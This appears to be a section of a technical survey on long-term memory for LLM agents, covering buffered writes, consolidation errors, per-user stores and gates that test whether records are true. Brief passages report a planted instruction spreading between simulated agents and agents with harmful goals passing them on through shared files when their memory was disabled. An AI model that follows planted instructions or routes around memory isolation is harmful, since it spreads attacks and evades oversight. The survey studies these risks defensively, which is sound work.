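*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang et al., 2025) gives an example from a LoCoMo conversation. Andrew says he has adopted a dog named Buddy and later mentions another called Scout. An untrained memory manager treats the second dog as a contradiction, deletes two records about Buddy and adds one about Scout. The agent would now probably say "one" if asked how many dogs Andrew has.

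In another conversation, Joanna says she would love to have turtles but is allergic to them. The same manager deletes a record that she finds turtles peaceful, even though she can both like turtles and be allergic to them. In both cases the new statement was true, but the manager caused the damage by misinterpreting it.

*Fortunate Recall* (2026) gives some idea of how often existing records are at risk. Its reimplementation of the Memory-R1 manager carried out 65,411 operations over 1,400 sessions:

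| Operation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 58,398 | 89.3% |
| Add a record | 5,083 | 7.8% |
| Update a record | 1,121 | 1.7% |
| Delete a record | 809 | 1.2% |

A small share of operations changed existing records, but there were almost two such changes for every five records added. The counts don't show how many of these changes were mistakes.

A buffer would not necessarily have stopped the manager from deleting the entry about Buddy. If Andrew mentioned Scout in a later session, the manager would have to make the same choice when that session ended. GAM avoids the deletion because it only adds topics. Its protection of settled records may therefore come as much from appending as from isolation, and the experiments don't separate the two.

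### What the end of a topic reveals

Waiting does help when a correction arrives in time. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested this with conversations in which someone mentions early on that an employee is an administrator, though the employee's access level is actually lower. Kwon gave each whole session to Mem0 and to LangMem, another memory product, and then had an agent use the stored memory to decide on 16 requests.

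When the session included a correction, both products stored the lower level and the agent granted none of the requests. When the change had happened outside the session, both kept the old role as a current fact, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with Mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. Each condition had only four sessions, and Kwon didn't compare these results with writing after every turn. Still, the results fit the view that a memory writer can resolve a contradiction when it receives both sides together.

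A falsehood that nobody corrects passes the boundary intact, because GAM's boundary prompt checks only whether the subject has changed. If Alice answered questions consistently about her false claim to have managed a team of twenty, the claim would form a complete and coherent topic, and that topic would end the same way as a true account.

A single conversation may also be too short to show which experiences belong together. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave agents a stream of puzzles of six types and let them choose what to keep. An agent's store covered all six types only after 71 steps, or 568 examples. Agents that had to draw lessons at every step often merged puzzles of different types. These results support delaying consolidation, but for much longer than one topic lasts.

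### Errors that consolidation adds

Consolidation can record an unconfirmed claim as fact. In Kwon's tests, someone remarked that a user had mentioned an employee's promotion. Mem0 and LangMem both rewrote the remark as a definite statement every time, while a store that kept the original wording never did.

The change of wording affected decisions. When their memory recorded the employee as an administrator without qualification, five models granted 81% of requests, which was every request an administrator could approve. When the memory included "probably", they granted between 0% and 40%. These were constructed cases, but GAM has the same risk because its summary prompt asks for "the fewest words possible", and a model following that instruction could easily drop "probably".

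Summaries can also lose signs that a fact is temporary. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026) examines this by changing only the user's wording, for instance from the simple present to the present progressive. "I'm working in Berlin" suggests a shorter stay than "I work in Berlin", and a note that reads "works in Berlin" doesn't preserve that difference.

In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied summaries of hostile conversations. They simulated 200 pairs of online discussions with GPT-4o-mini. The first agent to reply was hostile in one discussion of each pair and constructive in the other, and all later agents had neutral instructions. Each later agent saw a running summary and the message it was answering. A classifier scored texts for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a warning.

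Every summary passed, with average scores of 0.085 after a hostile start and 0.0007 after a constructive one. But the next replies averaged 0.141 and 0.001, a gap of 0.140. The gap was still 0.097 when agents saw only the summary and not the preceding message. Apparently, a summary can leave out the insults but keep enough of the conflict to make later replies hostile.

Wang and colleagues found that rewriting the finished summary left a gap of 0.086, while cleaning hostile messages before the model summarised them reduced it to less than 0.001. They conclude that cleaning should come first. The comparison is not quite fair, because the early cleaning also removed hostility from the message that the next agent was answering. The effect also varies by model, and with Llama 3.1 8B the gap was only 0.015 without any defence.

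The practical lesson for write isolation is to inspect the raw buffer before summarising it. Wu and colleagues note that privacy filters would fit naturally at this stage in GAM, but GAM includes none.

### Damage from repeated rewriting

Zhang and colleagues tested whether lessons survive repeated consolidation. They used 19 puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a visual reasoning benchmark, and GPT-5.4 could solve all of them without memory. The model then wrote lessons with access to the correct solutions, so bad source material could not explain any later failure.

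When the model updated its lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 10 of the 19 puzzles after ten rounds. When it wrote lessons from the whole set in one update, it still solved all 19. In ten repetitions on a wider set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten rounds.

To find the cause, the researchers restricted what each update could see or change.

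| How GPT-5.4 updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Added lessons and rewrote old ones | 43.2% |
| Added lessons, with old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, without rewriting | 64.0% |
| Added lessons, with old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept raw solutions and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

Flawed lessons seem to do much of their harm by influencing the next ones. In Zhang and colleagues' results, a ban on rewriting lessons in place gained 6.8 points, and hiding the old lessons gained another 20. The larger second gain suggests that rewriting in place is not the most damaging single step, although Zhang and colleagues call it that.

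GAM avoids both problems. It summarises each topic once, without showing the model earlier summaries, and never rewrites the summary. It is most like the version that scored 70.0%, which was still 6.6 points below raw solutions. The comparison is loose, because lessons about puzzles differ from summaries of conversations.

The problem persisted with stronger models. When GPT-5.5 had full control of its memory, its accuracy rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, so it kept part of the benefit.

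These results favour delaying consolidation, but they leave it unclear whether agents should consolidate at all. Agents that could choose whether to consolidate mostly kept raw examples, and they generally did better than agents that had to consolidate every time. Agents that could only keep or delete raw examples did at least as well as those that could choose.

### What the raw text can repair

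A defender of GAM can argue that errors in its summaries can be corrected because the raw text remains. If a summary wrongly gives 2015 or drops a "probably", the agent can check the recruiter's original words. Wu and colleagues add that someone could delete a false topic or link without retraining the model.

Keeping the raw text is a strong safeguard against errors that consolidation introduces, but only if someone notices the error or the search happens to return the right passage. GAM searches by topic before it looks at utterances, so if a summary omits Alice's education, the search could miss the correct date. The raw text also doesn't help when the original statement was false.

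Raw text can also bring back material that a summary would have softened. In Wang and colleagues' study, a hostile first agent raised the average toxicity of later messages by 0.268 when agents read the full transcript, and by 0.168 when they read a summary and the preceding message. Storage is also a problem, and Zhang and colleagues accept that an agent can't keep adding raw histories forever.

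*Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation* (2026) takes a different approach and eventually deletes the external copy. Its agent first stores facts outside the model and later trains the model on them. It removes a fact from the external store only if the retrained model answers enough test questions about it without retrieval:

(number of test questions answered correctly) / (number of test questions) ≥ τ

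This checks that consolidation preserved the fact, and GAM has no such check. But the expected answers come from the stored fact, so a false date would also pass. After the stored fact is deleted, the error would be in the model's weights, where it is harder to correct.

### Storing only finished episodes

A web-browsing task has a clearer end than a conversation. *WebCoach* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses that end as the release condition. After every step, a small model summarises the agent's progress. If the task is still running, the summary goes to a "coach", a second model that compares it with past episodes and may offer advice. The system stores the summary only when the task has ended, successfully or not.

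This keeps abandoned plans and temporary obstacles out of long-term memory without hiding them from the coach. The stored account can still be wrong. The small model also labels each episode as a success or failure, so a finished episode can enter memory with the wrong label, as in the self-grading loop described earlier.

On 643 tasks on live websites, WebCoach raised the success rate of a 38-billion-parameter model from 47.3% to 61.4% and of a 32-billion-parameter model from 49.5% to 57.1%. The success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 32.8% to 31.1%. The largest model's average time per task rose from 215 to 395 seconds.

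Liu and colleagues did not test a version that stored unfinished episodes, so the value of the rule is unknown. The rule probably doesn't account for most of the gain, because the largest model already reached 57.4% with a fixed memory of GPT-4o's past episodes, to which the agent added nothing.

### Giving one agent control of writing

Huang and colleagues class both WebCoach and Memory-R1 as forms of write isolation, but Memory-R1 doesn't fit the definition used here. Although only a memory manager can change the store, it may do so at every turn. If it misreads a statement, the error reaches long-term memory at once.

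The system's main safeguard is the training of its memory manager. The manager receives a new piece of information and the related records, then chooses whether to add, update or delete a record, or do nothing. A separate model answers a question from the resulting store, and the manager receives a reward if the answer exactly matches the reference answer. Yan and colleagues used only 152 training questions. In an example involving two dogs, the trained manager correctly made one update that named both.

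On LoCoMo with Llama 3.1 8B, a judge model accepted 62.7% of Memory-R1's answers and 45.7% of Mem0's. Much of this difference comes from training the model that answers the questions, because Memory-R1 scored 47.8% without that training.

Training also doesn't prevent new errors in merged records. In an example that Yan and colleagues present as a success, the trained manager records that Joanna is allergic to "most reptiles, including turtles and cockroaches". Joanna had mentioned both allergies, but the manager misclassified cockroaches as reptiles when it merged them.

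*Memory-R2* (2026), a later system of the same kind, prompts its manager to make "non-destructive" updates and to delete a record only if new information proves it false. The prompt also limits each record to 20 words, which could force the manager to drop details when it merges facts. A model may not follow such instructions, whereas a buffer prevents early writes whatever the model does.

### Consolidating between sessions

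*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) tested offline consolidation for a coding agent. The system keeps a permanent log of everything that happened. Between sessions, a model derives typed notes from the log, looks for contradictions and marks outdated notes. The model can block a note from retrieval but can't alter the log.

The benchmark has 60 sequences of three coding sessions. The first two contain information that the agent needs in the third, such as a reviewer's rule that exports from one module must carry an exact marker. The agent can't guess the marker, and hidden tests check whether its code reproduces it. Singh ran each sequence three times with GPT-5.5, for 180 attempts per type of memory.

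| Memory | Attempts passed |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Derived notes, with consolidation forced over the whole store | 70 |
| Derived notes | 80 |
| Original text, through the same retrieval system | 84 |
| Original text, in a simple store | 89 |
| Derived notes and original text | 95 |

Memory helped a great deal, but the difference between 95 and 89 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.518). That doesn't prove the two designs are equally good. In a second study with a plan fixed in advance, the two designs passed 83 and 82 attempts. Turning off contradiction repair raised the score for derived notes from 80 to 88, although Singh did not test that difference for significance.

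The benchmark favours stores that keep the original wording. In an earlier set of 22 sequences, 18 depended on text that appeared word for word in a previous session. Consolidation might be more useful to an agent that has to combine many experiences. As in GAM, the design also combines delayed consolidation with a permanent copy of the source. Singh did not compare consolidation between sessions with the same consolidation during sessions.

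## Separate stores for kinds of memory, users and agents

A buffer like GAM's protects long-term memory by delaying when new material enters it. Designers can also divide memory into several stores. The agent then writes each new record immediately, but to only one store, so an error there can't overwrite records in the others. This isn't write isolation as defined earlier, because the write doesn't depend on any condition. Some designs divide records by kind, and others by the user, session or agent they belong to.

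### One store for each kind of record

Ha and colleagues built MemGuard to prevent mix-ups between kinds of record. It has separate stores for events, general facts (including preferences) and procedures. In their example, a user asks about taking ibuprofen for a headache. An asthma warning, a friend's recovery and advice to recommend common painkillers would each go into a different store.

MemGuard handles a conversation and a later question as follows:

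1. A language model splits the conversation into records, each of exactly one kind, with a title, details and a date. If someone says that they painted a sunrise last year and that painting relaxes them, the model writes an event and a general fact.
2. The model reads the conversation a second time for anything it missed.
3. It links related records with labels such as "derived from", "context for" or "contradicts". A graph holds these links and spans all three stores.
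4. It compares each new record with the 20 most similar records of the same kind, then adds it, uses it to update one of them, or skips it. The friend's recovery therefore can't overwrite the asthma warning.
5. When a question arrives, a model acting as a router estimates how useful each kind of record will be. The system divides its search budget accordingly and searches each store separately.
6. The system follows links from the records it has found, ranks the results by similarity to the question, and gives the best 20 to the model that answers.

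If the router gives a kind of record the weight w and the total budget is K records, that kind receives w × K places, rounded down. Suppose, with invented weights, that the router assigns 0.6 to general facts, 0.15 to events and 0.25 to procedures for the ibuprofen question. With a budget of 20, the search returns 12 general facts, three events and five procedures. The asthma warning competes only with other general facts, so the friend's recovery can't displace it. But if the router gave general facts a weight of 0.05, they would have only one place, and a record such as "the user often gets headaches" might take it instead of the asthma warning.

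The warning matters only if the user has asthma, which would be in another record that barely resembles the question. A link from the warning can bring that record in. The system joins the two texts and computes

score = similarity to the question × 0.85^(d − 1),

where d is the number of links between them. With an invented similarity of 0.7, a record one link away scores 0.7 and a record two links away scores about 0.6.

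Separate stores don't protect a record from false records of the same kind. MemGuard's instructions classify anything that happened at a particular time in the past as an event, so Alice's graduation in 2012 and the false date of 2015 would both go into the store for events. The false date could still replace the true one, although this is less likely because the instructions tell the model to add a record when it is unsure whether to update. The design also depends on the model sorting memories correctly. If the model records the friend's recovery as "ibuprofen is effective for headaches", that claim goes into the same store as the warning.

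Ha and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis to make a plot in which the three kinds of record form distinct clusters. This method looks for the directions that best separate groups with given labels, so the plot could show clear clusters even if the model had sorted many records wrongly.

### Cleaner records, but not always better answers

On HaluMem, the benchmark that tests extraction, updating and answers separately, MemGuard had by far the most accurate records.

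| Measure | MemGuard | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of records | 89.5% | 61.9% (Mem0, graph version) |
| Recall of facts | 90.5% | 74.1% (MemOS) |
| Correct updates | 70.8% | 62.1% (MemOS) |
| Correct answers | 59.5% | 67.2% (MemOS) |

A partly supported record earns half credit, so MemGuard's accuracy of 89.5% means that between 10% and 21% of its records contained something unsupported. For the graph version of Mem0, the range is 38% to 76%.

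The systems ran on different models, which accounts for much of this gap. MemGuard used GPT-4.1-mini, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, while the other systems used GPT-4o for both. Ha and colleagues call the comparison conservative because they consider GPT-4o the stronger model. But when they ran MemGuard with GPT-4o on a random fifth of the data, its accuracy was 74.5%. That is almost 13 points above the best other system, less than half the original lead of nearly 28 points.

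MemGuard's search found the necessary evidence for about 90% of the questions, but the system answered fewer than 60% correctly. Most of the errors must therefore arise when the model composes its answer, a step MemGuard isn't designed to control.

On LoCoMo's answerable questions, with GPT-4o-mini, MemGuard's average works out to about 71.5%, compared with 75.8% for MemOS. MemGuard's overall average of 75.5% includes the unanswerable questions, on which it scored 89.5%. On LongMemEval, another test of long conversations, MemGuard scored 60.0%, compared with 66.4% for Mem0 and 77.8% for MemOS.

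MemGuard's score on unanswerable questions is more encouraging, since Ha and colleagues had traced almost all errors on such questions to bad writes. A-Mem, the only other system tested on them, scored 68.8%. The gap was smaller with GPT-4.1-mini, where MemGuard scored 75.1% and A-Mem 64.4%. A larger search budget raised MemGuard's average accuracy but made it answer more questions it should have declined.

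### Why separation alone lost evidence

Ha and colleagues also removed parts of MemGuard and tested what remained on PerLTQA, a set of questions about people's personal histories.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One shared store | 76.30% |
| Separate stores | 69.71% |
| Separate stores and routing | 74.18% |
| Separate stores, routing and links (full system) | 79.44% |
| Full system without the second reading | 77.74% |

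Separating the stores lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. Ha and colleagues attribute the drop to strict separation breaking up the evidence. This could happen because, without a router, the search presumably divides the 20 places equally, giving each store six or seven. A question that needs ten general facts would then get at most seven, while irrelevant procedures fill another six. Routing corrects this by giving more places to the stores the question needs.

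One statement can also end up split between two stores. Suppose the recruiter says that Alice turned down a post in Berlin because she doesn't want to move. MemGuard stores the event (she turned down the post) separately from the general fact (she doesn't want to move). If the recruiter later asks why Alice turned down the post, the search finds the event but may miss the reason, which mentions neither Berlin nor the post. A link between the two records restores the connection.

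The full MemGuard system scored 3.1 points higher than the shared store, but this doesn't show that separation helped. Links alone added 5.3 points, and the comparison doesn't include a shared store with links, which might have done as well as MemGuard or better. The test also scores answers, not records, so separation could have made the records cleaner without affecting this result.

MemGuard is slow to write because it makes several model calls before each write. Writing ten entries took 17.8 seconds on average, and more than 27.9 seconds in a tenth of cases, compared with about 0.2 seconds for MemOS. The MemOS figures come from its own developers and perhaps from different hardware, but that is unlikely to explain a ninetyfold difference. MemGuard's searches took 0.65 seconds, slightly longer than MemOS's 0.44. An agent can write in the background while the user carries on, but it can't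 retrieve a new record until the write is complete.

### How one user's records mislead another

A record that is right for one user can be wrong for another. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about a hospital database for several people. One user asks how many patients there were last year, explaining that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this interaction. Another user then asks the same question but means the calendar year, and the agent answers two when the right answer is zero.

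To measure such failures, the researchers wrote 34 conventions that were reasonable for one user, such as rounding costs to whole numbers. They saved each one in shared memory and gave the agent related tasks from other users. The agent, which used GPT-4o, could do all the tasks without the convention in memory. Two sets of tasks used hospital databases (MIMIC-III and eICU), and for these the agent retrieved past questions with the code that answered them. The third set used a simulated Slack workspace, in which the agent saw the whole shared conversation.

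They also tried cleaning the text before each write. A model removed the user's own definitions, preferences and working habits, and the system stored nothing if the model couldn't separate these from the reusable part. The table shows how often the saved convention changed the outcome for the later user.

| Setting | Without cleaning | With cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 60% | 41% |
| eICU | 71% | 33% |
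| Slack | 57% | 6% |

Cleaning worked well in Slack, where the memory was only text. In the databases, it removed the sentence about rounding but left the rounding command in the saved code, which the agent then copied. Working methods were the hardest to remove because they shape the whole program rather than one line.

The later user would often have no sign that anything was wrong. In eICU without cleaning, 98% of the failures were wrong answers and 2% were missing ones.

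The results show that the agent readily applied one user's conventions to another user's tasks, even though nobody had entered anything false. These percentages don't measure how common the problem is in practice, because Yang and colleagues designed the conventions to cause errors in other contexts and chose later tasks to which the conventions seemed relevant.

Evidence on shared memory between agents is more mixed. Ding and colleagues cite an experiment in which harmful instructions spread more readily among agents with shared memory than among those with separate memories. *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) tested whether a store could pass on a grader's bias. It stored whichever of four answers scored highest each time with a grader that preferred long answers. Agents that later read the stored answers changed their behaviour when they ran on an older DeepSeek model, but not when they ran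 on a newer DeepSeek model or Claude Sonnet 4.6. A bias towards citing authorities did not carry over in any of 15 controlled runs. The study used only six test tasks, with a single run for Claude, so it is weak evidence that newer models are safe from such effects.

### Namespaces and private memory

Private stores would have kept the first user's definition of "last year" from reaching the second user. Many systems create private stores with namespaces, which are labelled sections of a larger store. The recruiter's preferences might be under "/recruiting/user-17/preferences", and an agent working for another recruiter would search a section with a different user number.

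In *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) advises developers to divide memory by session, user, customer, agent or group, depending on the work. In Amazon's memory service, the developer writes a path template such as "/support-agent/{actorId}/preferences", and the software fills in the user's identifier with each request. A separate permission policy limits which sections each agent can reach, so a request still fails if the agent constructs the wrong path.

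AWS warns against sharing by default but doesn't oppose all sharing. For example, a company's support agents can reasonably read the same product information if a developer has created a shared section and given them access to it. The guidance includes no measurements of how much private sections reduce contamination.

Consumer products also keep memory private by default. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to one user's account. Mem0 stores all users' records in one database and filters each search by labels for the user, agent, session and application.

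Filters protect users only if every route to the records applies them. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a test of a shared memory with access limits. Of 164 searches that should have returned nothing, 43.9% returned restricted records. The limits also kept four of 28 permitted searches from finding the record they should have found.

ElephantBroker, an open-source memory system that Lupascu and Lupascu (2026), in *ElephantBroker*, describe, lets developers choose how strictly to filter searches.

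| Level | How it searches | Default for |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Filters records during the search and turns off keyword search, which can return records from outside the boundary | Personal assistants |
| Loose | Searches by every method, then removes results from other sessions or users | Coding, managerial and worker agents |
| None | Searches everything without a filter | Research agents |

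Each record also has a scope that determines who can see it. During consolidation, the system can promote a record from one session to its owner, then to a team, an organisation and finally every deployment in the organisation. Promotion can spread errors as well as useful knowledge.

A related rule turns an event into a general fact once it has recurred in at least three sessions. Repetition is poor evidence of truth if the agent keeps rereading and saving its own mistake, as in the self-filling stores described earlier. Lupascu and Lupascu validated the system with more than 2,200 software tests. The tests check whether the components work as specified, but not whether agents end up with fewer false records.

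### Isolated workspaces

Agents that work together on one project need to exchange results, so fully private stores would not suit them. The MechMath Agent Team, a system for mathematical research that Cao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *MechMath Agent Team*, describe, combines private workspaces with controlled release. It works as follows:

1. A coordinating program, the orchestrator, starts an agent for one task, such as breaking a theorem into smaller steps. It gives the agent a file with only the material needed for that task.
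2. The agent can read approved material from earlier stages but can write only in its own folder. The file system prevents it from changing other agents' work.
3. The agent puts its result in a file. Other agents can receive the file only after it has passed validation and the orchestrator has approved its release.

An agent's failed attempts therefore stay in its own folder. In an open workspace, other agents could mistake a false step for an established result and build on it. If the shared results count as lasting memory, this is also a form of write isolation, because results are shared only after validation.

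The MechMath team solved 11 mathematical problems in two months, including some long-standing open questions. Cao and colleagues did not compare the team with a version that had an open workspace, so we don't know how much isolation contributed. Mathematics also suits this design unusually well, because one of the agents can check proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. The recruiter's agent has no comparable way to verify when Alice graduated.

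### What a compartment contains

A compartment limits who else an error can affect, but it doesn't protect its own user. If the false date is in one recruiter's private store, colleagues' agents won't retrieve it, but that recruiter's agent will use it whenever Alice's experience comes up.

*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) shows the same limit in a test that planted a harmful instruction in what one of two simulated agents observed. When a single model call chose actions for both agents, the instruction also affected the other agent in 60% to 100% of runs, though each batch had only five runs. Separate calls stopped the instruction from spreading, even though the agents still shared their task lists and memory, but did not stop an agent from following an instruction in its own observations. The experiment separated model calls, not memory stores, so it supports the argument about memory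 only by analogy.

Private stores may not reduce the average number of people an error affects. Suppose 50 recruiters use the same kind of agent, and an agent has a 2% chance of misreading Alice's date (both figures are invented). If the recruiters share one record, there is a 2% chance that all 50 get the wrong date, which averages to one recruiter. If each has a private store, an average of one recruiter still gets the wrong date. An error is then very unlikely to affect everyone, but at least one recruiter will probably have the wrong date. One correction would fix the shared record, whereas someone would first have to find the faulty private one.

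Other records are right for only one user, such as the definition of "last year" as the past 12 months. Keeping these private prevents errors for other users without withholding anything they need. The user who gave that definition could still get a wrong answer if they later ask about the calendar year and the agent uses the past 12 months.

Agents may also be able to get around separate stores. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with agents whose instructions gave them harmful goals. When the researchers turned off the agents' memory, some agents passed the goals on through shared files.

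### The price of not sharing

Agents with private memories lose the benefit of what other agents have learned. If one recruiter's agent works out how to use a difficult job site, other recruiters' agents must still work it out for themselves. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, measured this loss with ShareMem, a system that shares procedures between users but keeps preferences private. For example, a shared procedure might include a step to check how the user likes to name files, and the agent then looks up the answer in that user's own store.

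They divided example tasks from a web-browsing benchmark among 20 simulated users and varied how often a user's new task involved a website the user already had experience with. In the condition without sharing, each agent used only its own user's experience.

| Tasks where the user had experience of the website | Gain from sharing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.1 points |
| 50% | 1.3 points |
| 99% | −0.1 points |

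Private memory was therefore a disadvantage only for users who lacked relevant experience. The gain from sharing also depended on the quality of the shared procedures. When these came from correct human demonstrations, sharing raised the proportion of correct steps from 41.9% to 46.6%. When they came from the agents' own attempts, including failed ones, it rose only from 40.4% to 40.7%. An organisation that can't check its agents' work may lose very little by keeping their memories separate.

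In another version, where agents could also retrieve other users' preferences, scores on a coding benchmark were 1.3 to 7.6 points lower than with ShareMem, depending on the model. This happened even though labels named the source of each preference and agents were instructed not to let other users' preferences override the current user's. Hu and colleagues then examined the failures in which an agent had seen other users' preferences. A model judged each failure three times, and in 3.4% of them it concluded every time that the agent had wrongly applied another user's preference. For Gemma 4 26B, the figure was 10.7%.

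Other users' preferences can also crowd out the current user's. This version reserved seven of every ten search results for the current user's preferences. When the researchers removed that rule and ranked all preferences by similarity, fewer than two of the ten results belonged to the current user on average, and performance fell.

How procedures enter the shared store also seems to matter. ShareMem first consolidates new experience in the user's own store, then passes only the changes it accepts there to the shared store. On three sets of coding tasks, this scored 0.2 to 6.0 points higher than writing to the shared store directly from each session, and it used about half as many tokens to build the memory. On the set with the largest gain, the shared store ended with a single record, compared with 82 under direct writing. That gain may have come from keeping unhelpful records out, since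 a single record is unlikely to hold much shared knowledge.

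## Checking whether a record is true

Buffers and separate stores control when a record enters long-term memory and what it can affect there, but they do not test whether the record is true. An admission gate can test a record before the agent stores it. Designers have built gates that test whether the record will be useful, whether its source supports it, or whether it is true. A record can pass one of these tests and fail another.

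| Candidate record | Useful? | Supported by its source? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice graduated in 2012 (the recruiter said so, correctly) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alice graduated in 2015 (the agent misread 2012) | Yes | No | No |
| Alice has managed a team of twenty (she claimed this falsely) | Yes | Yes | No |
| The recruiter said good morning | No | Yes | Yes |

A gate that tests only for usefulness would store the misread date. Checking whether the conversation supports each record would keep the date out, but Alice's false claim would still be stored. To detect that the claim is false, the agent needs evidence from outside the conversation.

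### Weighing several factors

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, describe A-MAC, a gate that scores each candidate record from 0 to 1 on five factors:

- **Utility (U):** a language model's rating of how useful the record is likely to be later.
- **Confidence (C):** how closely the record's wording matches something in the conversation.
- **Novelty (N):** how much the record differs from those already in the store.
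- **Recency (R):** a score that halves about every 69 hours after someone mentions the information.
- **Type (T):** a score from fixed rules that favour lasting information, such as preferences, over passing states.

The total score of a record m is

S(m) = w₁U + w₂C + w₃N + w₄R + w₅T,

where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. A-MAC admits the record if S(m) reaches a threshold. It learns the weights and the threshold from labelled examples, and the best threshold was 0.55.

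Researchers disagree about what this gate measures. Zhang and Li treat it as a measure of usefulness that can't distinguish a false record from a true one. Chen and colleagues, who studied an append-only store of an agent's own answers, list factual confidence among the gate's factors. Chen and colleagues are right, because the formula includes factual confidence as C, but C is a weak test of whether a record is true.

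A-MAC computes C with ROUGE-L, which scores two texts by the longest series of words they share in the same order. If the recruiter says "Alice graduated in 2012", the false record "Alice graduated in 2015" shares three of four words and scores 0.75. The true record "Alice finished her degree in 2012" also shares three words but scores only 0.6 because it is longer. An exact copy would score 1, so the wrong year lowers C by 0.25. With each factor weighted 0.2, a record that would have scored 0.70 in total scores 0.65 and still passes.

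In tests on LoCoMo, A-MAC's decisions about which records to admit matched the labels with an F1 of 0.583. Removing the confidence factor lowered the F1 only to 0.568, while removing the type factor lowered it to 0.476. However, the labels came from tasks that depended on particular memories, so they seem to reflect whether a record was needed more than whether it was true. The test therefore can't show how many false records the confidence factor stops.

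### Scoring support five times

Zhang and Li's gate, ConsistencyGate, tests support directly. A language model receives the source text and the candidate record, and rates how strongly the text supports the record. A rating of 0 means that the text contradicts the record or doesn't support it, 0.5 means that the support is partial or ambiguous, and 1 means full support. The instructions forbid outside knowledge. The gate asks for five ratings and averages them:

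p = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) / 5

It admits the record if p is at least 0.7. The table applies this rule to Alice's records, with invented ratings.

| Source text | Candidate record | Ratings | Average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice graduated in 2012 | Alice graduated in 2012 | 1, 1, 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.98 | Admit |
| Alice graduated in 2012 | Alice graduated in 2015 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.02 | Reject |
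| Alice graduated in the summer of the London Olympics | Alice graduated in 2012 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.58 | Reject |
| "I managed a team of twenty" (false) | Alice has managed a team of twenty | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | Admit |

The gate handles both dates correctly when the source states the year. It rejects a true record when the source only implies the year, and it admits Alice's false claim.

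Repeating the question adds little. In Zhang and Li's tests, using ten ratings instead of one raised the share of admitted records that were true by less than two percentage points, as one would expect if the model usually repeats the same mistake. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 had a larger effect, reducing contamination from 6.9% to 1.2% with Qwen2.5-32B on synthetic text.

A faster version asks a yes-or-no question once and uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers:

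p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

This is 12 to 14 times faster and did at least as well as the five ratings on synthetic text, but it did worse on real conversations with all four models tested. With Qwen2.5-32B, for example, 40.0% of the admitted records were false, compared with 34.1% for the five ratings.

### Synthetic text and real conversations

Zhang and Li built three benchmarks, each with equal numbers of true and false records. MemContam uses five short texts, including a biography, a recipe and a spacecraft log. LoCoMo-Contam and MSC-Contam use real conversation datasets in which the researchers planted false details, such as "Germany" instead of "Sweden" as the country someone had moved from. The results with Qwen2.5-32B, converted from rates to counts, were as follows.

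| Benchmark | True records admitted | False records admitted | Contamination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemContam | 1,000 of 1,000 | 12 of 1,000 | 1.2% |
| LoCoMo-Contam | 29 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 34.1% |
| MSC-Contam | 38 of 41 | 22 of 41 | 36.7% |

On LoCoMo-Contam, the gate blocked 35 of the 50 false records but also 21 of the 50 true ones. On MSC-Contam, it blocked only three true records but let through more than half of the false ones. The contamination rates are similar, even though the gate was much stricter on LoCoMo-Contam.

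The synthetic test was easier because its texts state every fact explicitly, the gate received the right text each time, and some of the false records were crude. One method replaced a name such as "MIT" with "Another", and a fallback method appended "which is incorrect". Zhang and Li call the 1.2% result an upper limit on performance and don't expect it in normal use.

The gate kept more of the true facts in MSC-Contam because they came from short descriptions that speakers had stated outright. In the real conversations, facts were often implicit or spread over many turns.

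In the two conversation benchmarks, the gate compared each record with evidence already in memory rather than with the speaker's new statement. Before the test, the researchers put the correct version of each fact directly into memory, bypassing the gate. A speaker then stated either the correct or the altered version, and the agent extracted a record from the statement for the gate to check. If the gate had compared the record with the statement, it would have found full support for the altered version, "Caroline moved from Germany", because the speaker had just said so. These benchmarks therefore measure whether a record agrees with a memory that already contains the right answer.

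A deployed agent would rarely have that advantage. When the recruiter first mentions Alice's graduation, nothing in memory can confirm or contradict the date, so a gate that searched only memory would have to reject the new fact or guess. The seeded facts also explain why the agent's answers hardly improved on these benchmarks. The correct evidence was available whatever the gate decided, so F1 rose only from 0.227 to 0.230 on LoCoMo-Contam and from 0.338 to 0.356 on MSC-Contam. On MemContam, where the researchers had not seeded the answers, F1 rose from 0.474 to 0.840.

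Some of the admissions counted as false may be harmless. In one case, the planted error was a wrong date for a dance class, but the extracted record said only that Jon and Gina attended a class together. In another, the gate admitted "Melanie is into pottery", which the memory supported. Both count as errors because the speaker's original statement contained a false detail.

Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.3 70B made fewer mistakes than Qwen2.5-32B, while Llama 4 Scout made slightly more. All four models lost many true records on LoCoMo-Contam.

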